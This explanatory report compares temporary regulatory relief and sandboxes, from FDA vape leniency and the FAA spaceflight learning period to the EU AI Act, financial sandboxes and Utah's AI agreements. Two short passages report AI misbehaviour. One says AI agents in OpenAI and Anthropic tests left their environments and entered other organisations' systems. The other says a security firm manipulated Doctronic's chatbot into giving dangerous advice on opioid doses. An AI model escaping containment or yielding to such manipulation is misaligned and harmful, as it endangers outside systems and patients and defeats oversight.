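The FDA has also lost in court over its stricter decisions. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that the agency's repeated rejections of flavoured products amounted to a rule, which it should have opened to public comment, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Tells FDA To 'Rethink' Rule Behind E-Cig Rejection*. Grimm had also faulted the 2017 extension for the lack of public comment.

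Review can also improve a product. The grace period did not require vapes to have an age lock. The mango and blueberry pods that the FDA authorised in May 2026 work only after the user has verified their age with government identification and paired the device with a phone, according to HealthDay's *FDA Authorizes Fruit-Flavored Vapes for Adults* (2026).

### The learning period for spaceflight

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches and re-entries and protects people on the ground. In 2004 Congress barred it for eight years from regulating the safety of people on board, so that a young industry could develop with fewer burdens (Congressional Research Service, *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations*, 2026). The ban is known as the learning period.

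The learning period was originally due to end in 2012. Congress extended it to 2015, then to 2023, and then several times by a few months each. A law reauthorising the FAA extended it to 1 January 2025, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *FAA Reauthorization Clears Congress, Extends Learning Period*. In December 2024 a defence bill moved the date to 1 January 2028. Several of these extensions were part of laws that Congress needed to pass for other reasons, so few members had to defend a longer learning period on its merits.

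Despite the ban, the FAA may restrict a design or practice that has seriously injured or killed someone, or that contributed to an event with a high risk of doing so. It may also set requirements for the crew, because it treats them as part of the system that protects the public. Operators must warn everyone aboard of the risks in writing.

Payload's *Space Travel Needs More Time to Take Off, Companies Argue* reported that SpaceX, Blue Origin and Virgin Galactic all asked Congress for more time in 2023. The companies fly very different craft, and a rule written for one design could hold back another. In April 2025, an industry committee convened by the FAA found no urgent need for a new safety framework. Advisers to the FAA have also doubted that the agency has the money and staff to regulate passenger safety along with its other work.

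Congress required an independent assessment, and the FAA hired RAND, a research organisation, to carry it out. In 2023, RAND recommended that the learning period expire, and the FAA said that both it and the industry were ready to develop a new framework. Companies were meant to use the period to agree on voluntary safety standards, but in 2024 congressional auditors described progress as slow. Critics argue that companies would move faster if binding rules were approaching. The industry committee replied that standards had kept pace with an industry that was barely growing.

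That reply has some merit, because an industry that makes few flights learns little even over many years. But the same reasoning supports ending the period after a set number of flights or passengers instead of on a set date. Congress has not done this, and the FAA has acknowledged that its own indicators of readiness have no specific, measurable metrics, so nobody can say how much the industry still has to learn before the period should end.

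No tourist or government astronaut has died on a commercial mission, although a pilot died on a test flight in 2014. By the rule of three, even 100 flights without a death would be consistent with a fatal accident on up to 3% of flights.

If the ban lapses in 2028, passengers will still have to wait for rules. When the ban was due to expire in January 2025, the FAA expected to finish its rules around April 2028. The same delay after January 2028 would push them to the spring of 2031, unless the agency has done some of the work in advance. A fatal accident could bring rules sooner, but officials would be writing them in a hurry.

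### The AI Act's moving dates

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had duties since 2 August 2025, but they have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. Leading developers replace their models within months, so many of the older models will probably be out of use before the 2027 deadline.

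The law's most detailed duties concern high-risk systems, which include stand-alone systems for purposes such as hiring or lending and safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the stand-alone systems and a year later for those in products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Legislators adopted it on 8 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. A firm therefore gained little by paying to comply on time and would have saved money by gambling on a delay.

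The Omnibus made some rules stricter. From 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Older systems that must mark their output as AI-generated had a four-month transition, which ended the same day.

The main reason given for the postponement is that technical standards were late, as were some national authorities meant to enforce the law. A standard turns a broad duty, such as adequate accuracy, into steps a firm can follow, and a firm that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. The European Commission asked for these standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

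Since the standards are voluntary, the duties could have started without them. Each firm would then have had to work out its own way to comply and defend it to an authority that might not yet exist. Large companies can afford the lawyers for this more easily than small ones, and authorities in different countries might have reached different conclusions.

But late standards do not justify postponing every duty. An employer needs no technical standard to tell workers that it is about to use a high-risk system on them, yet the Omnibus postponed this duty too. The duties for general-purpose models started in 2025, although the Commission had not even requested standards for them. The Commission points developers to a code of practice instead. A code was easier to arrange for a few large developers than it would be for thousands of firms selling high-risk systems, but it shows that a duty can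 be workable without standards.

The Commission had first proposed that the high-risk duties start once it judged that standards and other support were available, or on set final dates if that took too long. Companies supply many of the experts who write the standards, so this would have given some of them a reason to work slowly. Legislators removed that incentive by choosing fixed dates. But they used the final dates from the Commission's proposal, so the duties cannot start early even if the standards are ready. If the standards are late again, the duties will start without them unless legislators postpone the duties again. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and objects that the Omnibus postponed the duties without fixing this.

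The postponement also enlarges a permanent exemption. The high-risk duties apply to a system sold before the start date only if its design later changes significantly. Under the Omnibus, one unit sold in time exempts all later units of the same type and model. A company that sells its first copy of a hiring program in November 2027 can still sell unchanged copies in 2030 without meeting the duties, while a rival that launches the same kind of program in January 2028 must comply from the start. Huber criticised this kind of division between old and new products. The exemption also gives the first company a reason to avoid major improvements, including ones that would make the program fairer. Among the older systems, only those intended for public authorities must eventually comply even if unchanged, by 2 August 2030.

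### How temporary relief becomes permanent

In October 1998 Congress barred states and cities for three years from introducing taxes on internet access, to protect a young industry while a commission studied the question. The ban was a tax rule rather than a review regime, but it worked like the learning period for spaceflight. The commission reported in 2000 without the two-thirds majority it needed to make formal recommendations. Congress extended the ban in 2001, let it lapse in November 2003, and restored it retroactively a year later. It extended the ban for seven more years in 2007 and for shorter periods from 2014.

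In February 2016 Congress passed a trade law that made the ban on taxing internet access permanent and required the few states with older taxes to end them by mid-2020. Almost nine in ten American adults were online by then, so the industry no longer needed protection as a newcomer. But households would have noticed a new tax on their bills more readily than the revenue their states were losing, which was spread across state budgets.

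A court ruling made the relief permanent for laboratory-developed tests, which are medical tests that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. The FDA long maintained that the 1976 device law covered these tests, but it generally chose not to enforce the law because most were simple tests for a hospital's own patients. By 2024 it estimated that some 1,200 laboratories offered about 80,000 of them, including genetic tests that guide cancer treatment. In May 2024 the agency issued a rule to phase out this leniency over four years. On 31 March 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down, holding that the tests are professional services and not devices. The FDA restored the regulation's old wording that September.

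The laboratories had a serious case for keeping the exemption. The government already inspects them under another law, although those inspections do not establish whether a test gives doctors useful information about a patient. In February 2020, the FDA's demand for emergency authorisation delayed laboratories' own coronavirus tests while the government's test was faulty.

The judge relied on the wording of the statute, so the FDA might have lost in 1980 too. But after a loss that early, Congress could have decided who should review the tests while there were few of them to disrupt. By waiting almost fifty years, the FDA let a large industry grow before anyone knew whether the agency had the power to regulate it.

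The table shows when each form of relief was first due to end, how that date moved, and what would end the relief now.

| Relief | Original end date | Extensions and changes | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-cigarettes on sale in August 2016 | Applications due August 2018, plus a year for review | November 2018; August 2022 (cancelled by a court); May 2020; September 2020; new leniency since May 2026 | An FDA decision on the product, a change of policy or a court ruling |
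| Ban on safety rules for people aboard spacecraft | December 2012 | 2015; 2023; several short extensions; January 2025; January 2028 | The expiry date; a serious accident permits some rules earlier |
| General-purpose AI models on the EU market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | None | The date |
| Stand-alone high-risk AI systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | The date |
| High-risk AI systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | The date |
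| High-risk AI systems sold before their duties start | None, except 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities | Later start dates protect more systems | A significant change in design |
| Ban on new internet access taxes | October 2001 | 2003; 2007; 2014; several short extensions; permanent since 2016 | A new act of Congress |
| Laboratory-developed tests | None until the 2024 rule, which set stages from 2025 to 2028 | A court struck down the rule in 2025 | Probably a new act of Congress |

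## Exemptions and supervised trials for new financial products

A firm given a grace period often has few obligations to the regulator in return, while a firm in a regulatory sandbox tests its product on a limited number of real customers, on terms agreed with the regulator, and reports the results. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms treat their customers, opened the first sandbox in 2016. Regulators in dozens of countries have copied it, and legislators have written sandboxes into AI laws.

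Financial regulators have also excused individual companies from rules by letter, and legislatures have excused whole markets by statute. These forms of relief differ widely in how much anyone learns from them and how easily they end.

### How the FCA's sandbox works

The FCA set out the design of its sandbox in a 2015 report, *Regulatory sandbox*, and judges each application on five criteria. The product must belong to the British financial market or support it. It must be a genuine innovation, and it counts in the firm's favour if a search finds few comparable products. Consumers must stand to benefit, directly or through more competition. The firm must need the sandbox and be ready to run a test. According to the *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), the FCA accepted 50 of the first 146 applications, and 41 of those 50 went on to test.

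The firm and an FCA case officer then agree on a test plan, which sets the number of customers, the safeguards, what the firm will measure and how long the test will last, usually three to six months. A start-up without a licence can get a restricted authorisation that covers only the test. A firm that already has a licence can ask for guidance on how the rules apply, a waiver of an FCA rule (the FCA cannot waive an Act of Parliament), or a letter promising no enforcement action if it keeps to the agreed terms.

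Safeguards depend on the product. In the first year, companies that tested automated investment advice had qualified advisers check it, and companies that used digital currencies to send money abroad had to guarantee the funds. Every firm needs an exit plan so that it can stop the test at any point with little harm to customers. Firms report to the FCA during the test and send a final report afterwards. To continue selling the product, a firm needs the same permissions as an ordinary firm, so a start-up must get the restrictions on its authorisation lifted.

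The FCA's sandbox favours new products, since an old product cannot enter even if testing it would be useful. But a firm that enters often gets a more limited licence and a case officer's attention, and the FCA may watch it more closely during the test than it watches an established competitor. A sandbox can therefore increase scrutiny of a new product, depending on which rules the regulator waives and how closely it supervises.

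The limits that protect customers can also hide harm, as with the small pilot in the two-period example. Suppose 1% of customers normally complain about a type of product, and a new version doubles that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a firm would need about 2,300 customers on the new version and as many on the old. A test with 200 customers would probably miss it. Six months is also too short to find out whether borrowers can repay a five-year loan. And if an adviser corrects the program's bad recommendations before customers see them, the test shows how well the program works with an adviser, even though the firm may plan to sell it without one.

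### More capital for firms, little evidence about customers

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues measured how the FCA's sandbox affected the firms in it, first in a 2020 working paper for the Bank for International Settlements and then in *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2024). The FCA picks promising applicants, so a simple comparison with other start-ups would mislead. Because firms entered in successive groups, the researchers instead compared those already in the sandbox with those that would enter later. As a check, they also compared sandbox firms with similar firms that never entered.

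After entering the sandbox, firms raised about 15% more capital than the comparison firms, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. The effect was larger for small and young firms, which investors know least about. In the 2024 version, sandbox firms were also more likely to survive and to take out patents. Comparing early with late entrants removes much of the selection problem, since the FCA chose both groups. Timing could still affect the results, because a firm may apply just when it is ready to look for investors.

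The study did not measure whether customers lost money, bought something unsuitable or had trouble getting redress. More capital could help or harm customers, because it lets a firm reach more people even if its product is harmful. Investors may also mistake admission to the sandbox for official approval of the product, which the FCA does not give.

Later research has also focused mostly on firms. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, for example, examined the effect on the wider fintech industry in a 2022 paper. Little research has examined customers' losses. A useful study would compare complaints and compensation per thousand customers at sandbox firms and at similar firms outside the sandbox for several years after the tests, when the sandbox firms are larger and no longer have a case officer. The British evidence so far supports the claim that sandboxes help start-ups raise money, but it provides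 little information about whether they make new products safer.

### Upstart's no-action letter

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) used a narrower tool, the no-action letter, in which an agency's staff tell one company that they do not intend to recommend action against it over a particular legal question. The bureau sent its first in September 2017 to Upstart, an online lending platform that used machine learning to decide who got a loan and at what price. Upstart's model considered applicants' education and work history as well as their credit records.

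Upstart was uncertain about the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and other characteristics. A model that doesn't use an applicant's race can still disadvantage one group if it uses something correlated with race, such as which college the applicant attended. The letter covered only this act and the bureau's regulation under it, lasted three years, and did not bind courts or other agencies. In return, Upstart agreed to test its model for discrimination and to compare the model's decisions with those of a hypothetical model that used traditional data and no machine learning.

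The bureau published results in August 2019. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than the traditional one, and the average interest rate on its approved loans was 16% lower. Approval rates rose by 23% to 29% in every racial, ethnic and sex group that Upstart tested. The bureau reported that Upstart's tests had found no disparities that required further analysis under the agreed plan.

Approval rates can rise for every group while the gap between groups grows. If a traditional model approves 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, and a new model approves 25% more applicants from each group, the rates become 62.5% and 50%, and the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 12.5. The published figures came from the company's own analysis and did not include how many of the additional borrowers later defaulted.

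In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published *Educational Redlining*, which described a possible problem that the bureau's summary had not mentioned. The group had requested quotes for hypothetical borrowers who differed only in their college. A graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid almost $3,500 more on a five-year, $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University. A handful of quotes cannot establish how the model treats applicants in general, and Upstart objected to the method. But the company agreed to a review by the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax. The reviewers later found lower approval rates for Black applicants and an alternative model that might narrow the gap, and they and Upstart disagreed about whether the company should have to adopt it.

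The bureau issued Upstart a second letter in November 2020. In 2022 Upstart wanted to add many new variables to its model, which the letter required the bureau to review first. Rather than wait, the company asked to end the letter early, and the bureau agreed that June. Upstart kept lending under the ordinary law and could change its model without the bureau's prior review. In any supervised trial of a product that changes often, the supervisor has to review each important change or accept that its evidence concerns an older version. A firm that finds the reviews too slow may decide that the relief is not worth having.

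That September the bureau dropped its policy on no-action letters. It had concluded that such programmes were ineffective and that some companies had publicly claimed benefits the bureau had never given them.

### The swaps law of 2000

Upstart's relief covered one company and one statute, but Congress had given much broader relief to swaps in December 2000. Swaps are contracts in which two parties exchange payments that depend on, for example, an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act removed most swaps negotiated privately between large institutions or wealthy individuals from the futures regulator's authority. It also barred the SEC from making most kinds of rules for swaps based on securities and stopped states from treating swaps as illegal gambling.

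Supporters of the law had a serious worry that a court might decide swaps were illegal futures, because futures generally had to trade on a regulated exchange. Losing parties could then have refused to pay. In 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the futures regulator, had asked whether the market needed new rules. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC objected that even asking created uncertainty. In 1999 a working group of senior officials recommended an exclusion for swaps to encourage innovation and keep the business in the United States, reasoning that sophisticated parties could look after themselves.

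The law exempted swaps as a category, without a cap or an expiry date, so the products could change greatly and remain exempt. Congress could have declared swaps enforceable and still required dealers to report them. Credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, were a small part of the market in 2000. They grew from $6.4 trillion at the end of 2004 to $58.2 trillion at the end of 2007, according to the *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011). These are notional amounts, the sums the contracts refer to, and they greatly exceed what the parties could lose. The insurer AIG sold many credit default swaps on mortgage securities without setting aside enough money to meet its obligations, and the government eventually committed more than $180 billion to rescue it.

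The commission that wrote the report called the 2000 law "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". Only six of its ten members, all chosen by Democrats, endorsed the report. Three of the four dissenters thought it too simple to blame either too little regulation or too much. The fourth, Peter Wallison, blamed government housing policy. He argued that AIG was an outlier and that the commission had found no evidence that swaps had spread failure from firm to firm.

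Wallison's point about AIG does not justify the exemption, since one failure required an enormous commitment from taxpayers. But it is hard to know what regulators would have done with the powers that Congress took away. Most senior officials at the time opposed using them, and a federal agency that supervised AIG's parent company failed to stop the trades. The law clearly left the authorities without routine reports on who owed what to whom, so in 2008 they had to find out while the firms were failing.

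Congress reversed the exemption in July 2010, six months before the commission reported. The Dodd-Frank Act required dealers to register and report their trades, and required standardised swaps to go through clearing houses, which stand between the two parties and collect collateral from both. The first clearing requirements took effect in 2013, more than twelve years after the exemption.

### The SEC's order for tokenized shares

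SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, distinguished limited trials from broad exemptions before the SEC exempted venues for tokenized shares. Its November 2025 letter, *Regarding Requests for Exemptive Relief from the Federal Securities Laws*, accepted a trial with limits on investors, transactions and time, but opposed exempting whole segments of the market from the legal definitions of a broker, dealer or exchange. SEC chairman Paul Atkins also promised relief "limited in time and scope" in *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Financial Innovation*.

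The order of 17 September 2026 has features of both an exemption and a supervised trial. It exempts a whole category of venue, but with an end date, caps and reporting duties. The programs that run the trading must be open to public inspection, though each venue sets its own standards for who may trade, as Morrison Foerster explains. A venue must stop trading a token whenever the main exchange halts the underlying share. Tokens that only track a share's price do not qualify. A second exemption covers firms that use their own money to supply tokens to a venue's pool. These firms need not register as dealers, even if they also quote prices to customers.

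No official has to approve a venue. According to *Plan B Is Already Operational* (crypto research regulation lab, 2026), a venue publishes a notice on its website at least 30 days before it opens and tells the SEC within one business day. It can offer up to 75 or 250 stocks, depending on their tier. The table compares these terms with those of the earlier devices.

| | FCA sandbox | Upstart's letters | Swaps law of 2000 | SEC order of 2026 |
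|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on entry | The FCA, case by case | The CFPB, case by case | The parties, if large or wealthy enough | The venue, after giving notice |
| Limit on exposure | Number of customers | One company | None | Number of stocks and trading in each |
| What the regulator learns | Test results | Approval rates and prices | Little | Trades, pool data and records |
| How relief ends | Usually after three to six months | After three years or earlier | A new act of Congress | On 17 September 2031, unless the SEC acts |

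The SEC should therefore learn far more than regulators learned about swaps. But venues don't have individually agreed test plans, so the SEC will have to decide for itself which data would reveal harm. One possible harm is a bad price. In a common design, the program keeps the product of the tokens and dollars in the pool constant. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokens and $100,000, which implies a price of $100 per token. A customer who buys 100 tokens leaves 900, so the pool must then hold 100,000,000 ÷ 900, or about $111,111. The customer pays about $11,111, an average of $111 per token. In a pool ten times the size, the same purchase would average about $101 per token.

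Trading caps limit total losses, but they also reduce the incentive to fund a large pool, and customers get worse prices in a small one. The SEC could check for this by comparing what customers pay with the price on the main exchange. This comparison is harder at night, when the main exchange is closed and there may be no good reference price.

Commissioner Mark Uyeda defended the order by citing earlier exemptions that helped launch money market funds, index funds and exchange-traded funds, according to WilmerHale. Those products succeeded, but his list leaves out exempted products that did not become popular. The relief could also last for decades. The first American exchange-traded fund opened in 1993, and the SEC issued more than 300 separate orders for such funds before it wrote a general rule in 2019. Money market funds also proved unsafe in 2008, when investors rushed to withdraw after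 one fund lost money and the Treasury had to guarantee the funds to stop the run.

### OKXICE and the companies that objected

The first venue to give notice was OKXICE, a joint venture between the crypto exchange OKX and Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange. Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *NYSE owner and crypto exchange OKX seek SEC clearance* that it planned to trade more than 60 stocks around the clock. An established exchange owner was thus among the first to use relief from the rules for exchanges, which shows that incumbents do not always oppose lighter review of new technology and may prefer it if they can use it too.

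The order lets an outside company tokenize a listed company's shares without that company's agreement. The venue cannot offer the tokens if the listed company objects within 30 days of receiving a notice, but trading can begin if it does nothing. In *A Time-Sensitive Update on New SEC Tokenization Rule* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that there was currently no process for removing the tokens once trading began. It advised companies to make sure that a notice sent to head office reached their lawyers, and noted that each new venue would start another 30-day period.

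More than 20 companies had objected by late October, according to Graham's *The SEC's innovation exemption is facing its first test* (2026). OKXICE's notice of 3 November listed 59, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Order Limits OKXICE Objections to Specific Third-Party Stock Tokens* (2026). Smith's *OKXICE launches 24/7 tokenized stock trading despite objections* (2026) reported that the count had reached 67, including Apple, Meta, Tesla and Netflix, by the time the venue launched later that month.

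The number does not show how many companies dislike tokenized shares. When a company that stays silent cannot object later, a cautious lawyer will object first and study the question afterwards. An objection also leaves the issuer free to create its own tokens or approve someone else's. *First TSV Trade Provides Template* (Basar, 2026) presents the first trade under the order, in shares of Canton Strategic Holdings, as a way for companies to put shares on a blockchain while keeping control.

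Because of the objections, OKXICE will not include tokens that outside companies issue for some of the most heavily traded American shares, so its results may not show the SEC how such trading would work across the whole market. In Legal 500's *A New Era For Trading In Tokenized Stock* (2026), lawyers from Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer left open whether the exemptions would lead to trading on an appreciable scale or would have to change first.

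In *SEC Innovation Exemption for Tokenized NMS Stocks and Distributed Ledger Trading Venues* (2026), SIFMA asked the SEC to reverse the default by requiring an issuer's consent, to allow more time to object, and to let a company opt out of all venues at once. It also complained that the order took effect before anyone could comment. Requiring consent would protect issuers from the consequences of a mislaid letter but would probably shrink the trial further. A single opt-out seems easier to justify, since it would spare companies repeated paperwork without removing stocks whose issuers don't object.

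The association also asked how the trading limits would apply across venues. If a cap allowed each venue 1% of a stock's trading, 20 venues could together reach 20%, which would no longer be a small trial. The SEC can close this gap before the order expires because it can change the terms at any time, a power regulators did not have over swaps after 2000.

### The CLARITY Act's AI Innovation Labs

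The SEC issued its order two days after the Senate failed to advance the CLARITY Act, a bill mainly about regulating crypto-assets. Section 10509 of the bill would have created "AI Innovation Labs", in which financial companies could test AI systems under relaxed rules. Senator Mike Rounds and others had proposed labs of the same name in a separate 2025 bill. Under that bill, a firm would ask its regulator to waive or modify particular rules for a test project and would propose another way to serve the purpose of those rules.

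Supporters of the labs argue that financial firms hold back useful AI because they cannot tell how older rules apply to it, and that regulators would learn from supervised tests. Opponents answer that firms can already innovate within the law. A coalition of 78 civil rights, labour, consumer and technology groups wrote to Senate leaders on 3 August 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026). The coalition wanted existing protections to apply in full to AI in finance, but did not oppose its use. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Coalition Urges Senate Not to Let Companies Waive Financial Regulations for AI* (2026) warned that exemptions would put customers' privacy, money and access to credit at risk.

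Upstart's experience offers some support to each side. The company tested an unusual lending model for years without a waiver of anti-discrimination law, which suggests that firms can often manage with a clear statement of how a regulator will apply the rules. But Upstart sought that statement because it was unclear how the law applied to its model, and without the letter, the comparison with a traditional model might never have become public.

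The merits of a trial would depend largely on which rules the regulator relaxed. A bank might reasonably ask to replace a model documentation requirement designed for simple formulas. American lenders must also tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, which is hard to do accurately with a complex model. Waiving that duty would remove one of the few ways rejected applicants can discover errors, and would make the trial less informative and less fair.

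The motion to advance the CLARITY Act failed 49 to 50 on 15 September 2026, short of the 60 votes it needed. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to propose the labs again.

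## Test permits and research exemptions for AI systems

The labs in the CLARITY Act would have served only financial companies. Other trial schemes for AI are broader. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up or join a sandbox for AI systems, Utah lets companies test AI under individual agreements, and a bill in Congress would let them apply for relief from many kinds of federal rules. In each case a company must ask first, and officials can attach conditions. The AI Act also has a research exemption that companies can use without asking anyone. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had left test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Lawyers and officials disagree about whether the exemption covers tests like these.

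### Sandboxes and field tests under the AI Act

A sandbox under the AI Act is for systems that are not yet on the market. Any company developing such a system may apply if it meets the selection criteria. The current text, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the European Commission to write detailed rules under which authorities answer applicants within three months and small firms normally pay nothing. The company and the authority then agree on a plan that sets the test's aims, methods, conditions and length.

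The Act does not explicitly let authorities waive its requirements for companies in a sandbox, as FARI, a Brussels AI institute, pointed out in 2025. But authorities may not fine a participant that keeps to the sandbox plan and follows their guidance in good faith. The same protection can cover other laws if the authorities responsible for them helped to supervise the test. The company still has to compensate anyone it injures. If a hiring program unfairly rejected women during a trial, the company could avoid a fine, but the applicants could still sue.

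Protection from fines matters little before December 2027, when the main duties for high-risk systems begin. Companies may care more about the exit report, in which the authority describes the test and its results. Officials who later check whether the product complies must take the report "positively into account". It becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree, so outsiders will often have to rely on the annual report published by the same authority that ran the test.

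Sandboxes do relax the rules on personal data. A company in a sandbox may reuse data lawfully collected for another purpose, but only to develop systems that serve a substantial public interest, such as detecting disease. It may do so only if anonymous data would be inadequate for the task, and the work must not lead to decisions about the people in the data.

A company can also test a high-risk system on real people without entering a sandbox. It sends a test plan to the national market surveillance authority, and if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law requires explicit approval. The test can last up to six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why.

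Participants in these field tests must give informed consent, and they can leave at any time without giving a reason. Police may skip consent if asking would make the test impossible, but the test must then have no negative effect on the people involved. The company must report serious incidents, accept unannounced inspections, and pay for any damage under ordinary liability law. It must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

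That last condition probably protects people most, but it works only when a decision can be undone, as when an employer reconsiders a rejected job application. Since July 2026, member states have been able to allow field tests of AI in products such as vehicles under much the same conditions, although a car crash cannot be reversed. Consent protects only the people who take part in a test, such as passengers, who can refuse to ride in the car. It does not protect pedestrians, because nobody asks for their consent.

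### A late start in Europe

Member states were supposed to have their sandboxes working by August 2026, but legislators moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. In September, EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) described much of the AI Act's system for experiments as designed but not yet operational. Spain started early, under a 2023 national decree, and chose 12 high-risk systems for its sandbox in 2025. Participants practised meeting the coming rules, and officials used the experience to write guides for other companies. This preparation is useful, but it cannot show whether products that went through a sandbox cause customers less harm.

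The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) lists three expected benefits: better policy, products that comply with the law, and safer products for consumers. It draws partly on a World Bank study of financial technology. Researchers in that field have mostly measured how firms fare, so the claim about safer products has the least support. The World Bank warned that extra paperwork and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits.

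On 4 December 2026, the Council of the EU, where national governments meet, announced common principles for sandboxes of all kinds, not only those for AI. According to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026), governments should set clear conditions for entry, including who is liable, and plan how a product will reach the market afterwards. They should also have procedures to suspend or end experiments that fail or could cause harm. The principles include guidance on collecting and analysing results, which would have helped British regulators in 2016.

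Governments can ignore the principles, because a Council recommendation does not bind them. In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) nevertheless sees the Commission's proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. That may be right, but the Commission did no impact assessment, according to a Dutch government summary, 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026), so it has not estimated how much simpler the rules would become or what supervising the trials would cost the authorities.

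### How Utah makes an agreement

Banta (2026) reported in *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* that Utah's Office of AI Policy lets companies test AI under customised oversight while the office studies where the state might need more rules. A 2024 law created the office and authorised it to sign "regulatory mitigation agreements" with companies and the state agencies whose rules are affected.

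To get an agreement from Utah, a company must show that it has the expertise and money to run the test and a plan to monitor the risks. It must also show that the possible benefits to consumers may outweigh the risks of looser enforcement. The agreement limits the test, for example by the number and type of users, and lists the safeguards and the relief. Typical relief is a smaller fine or time to correct a violation before the state imposes a penalty. Under the 2024 law, an agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it once for the same period. State laws that the agreement does not mention still apply, and Utah cannot waive federal law.

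The office chose mental-health chatbots as an early subject and made its first agreement with ElizaChat, which makes a chatbot for teenagers. In 2025 Utah's legislature passed a law that requires such chatbots to disclose that they are not human and restricts what companies do with users' data. The new office helped produce a rule within about a year, much faster than the FDA produced one for e-cigarettes. But the office had also consulted therapists and companies, so the trial may have contributed little to the rule.

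### An AI system that renews prescriptions

In January 2026 Utah announced an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. A patient pays $4 and answers the system's questions. The system then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor. It can renew about 190 common drugs but not, for example, opioids or drugs for attention disorders. A doctor had to approve the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before they took effect, and the company took out malpractice insurance that covers the AI.

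This relief goes well beyond a smaller fine because it lets an AI system prescribe, which states normally reserve for licensed professionals. It also adds some supervision, because the company must agree on a test plan with a state AI office, which an ordinary online clinic does not have to do.

Doctronic supported its case with its own researchers' study of 500 urgent-care cases. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan agreed in 99.2%. Four disagreements in 500 cases are consistent with a true disagreement rate of about 2%. The study also did not test prescription renewal, which requires a doctor to notice what has changed since the last prescription. A blood pressure drug can become dangerous if the patient's kidneys start to fail, and a blood test may show that well before the patient has any symptoms to report.

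The doctors' review of early renewals is better evidence because it covers the right task. If they find no dangerous renewals among 250, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 1.2% on the rate of dangerous renewals, which is too high to rule out rare but serious mistakes. Restarting the count for each drug class helps, since a mistake that occurs with one class may never occur with another.

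State officials planned to track safety, how promptly patients got their drugs, whether they took them, and what the service cost. Most of these are easy to measure from Doctronic's and the pharmacies' records. Safety is harder, because a patient with a bad reaction goes to a hospital and may never tell the company. To measure harm, Utah would need to compare hospital admissions for these patients and for similar patients who renewed through a doctor. The comparison could favour the AI even if it makes occasional mistakes, because some patients miss doses when they cannot get a renewal in time, and busy doctors approve many renewals with little checking.

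The trial would also need to check whether patients deceive the system. In early 2026, the security firm Mindgard reported that it had manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot into giving dangerous advice, including about opioid doses. The Utah trial excludes opioids, and ordinary patients are not professional security testers. But a patient who wants to stay on a drug has a reason to hide a side effect, and a doctor who knows the patient may be harder to fool.

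The trial can end when the agreement expires or when the office removes the company. The 2024 law sets no error rate at which a test must stop, so the decision is left to an office that is also supposed to encourage innovation. Large drug trials often have an independent board that reviews results during the trial and can recommend stopping it. An AI agreement could require a similar board, or at least set in advance the number of bad renewals that would suspend the system.

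### Ten-year waivers in the SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. Under the bill, a company could apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to have a federal rule waived or modified for its AI product, describing the product's risks and how it would limit them. The office would pass the application to the agency responsible for the rule, and the agency would consider financial harm, deception, and dangers to health and safety. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for a total of ten years.

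An agency would generally have 90 days to answer. If it missed the deadline, the White House office would presume the agency had no objection. If the agency refused, the company could appeal, and the White House office could overrule the refusal.

Supporters argue that many federal rules assume a human worker or an older machine, and that a start-up could deal with one office more easily than with a dozen agencies. A deadline would also stop an agency from refusing by never replying. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, calls the bill an "unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation" in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*.

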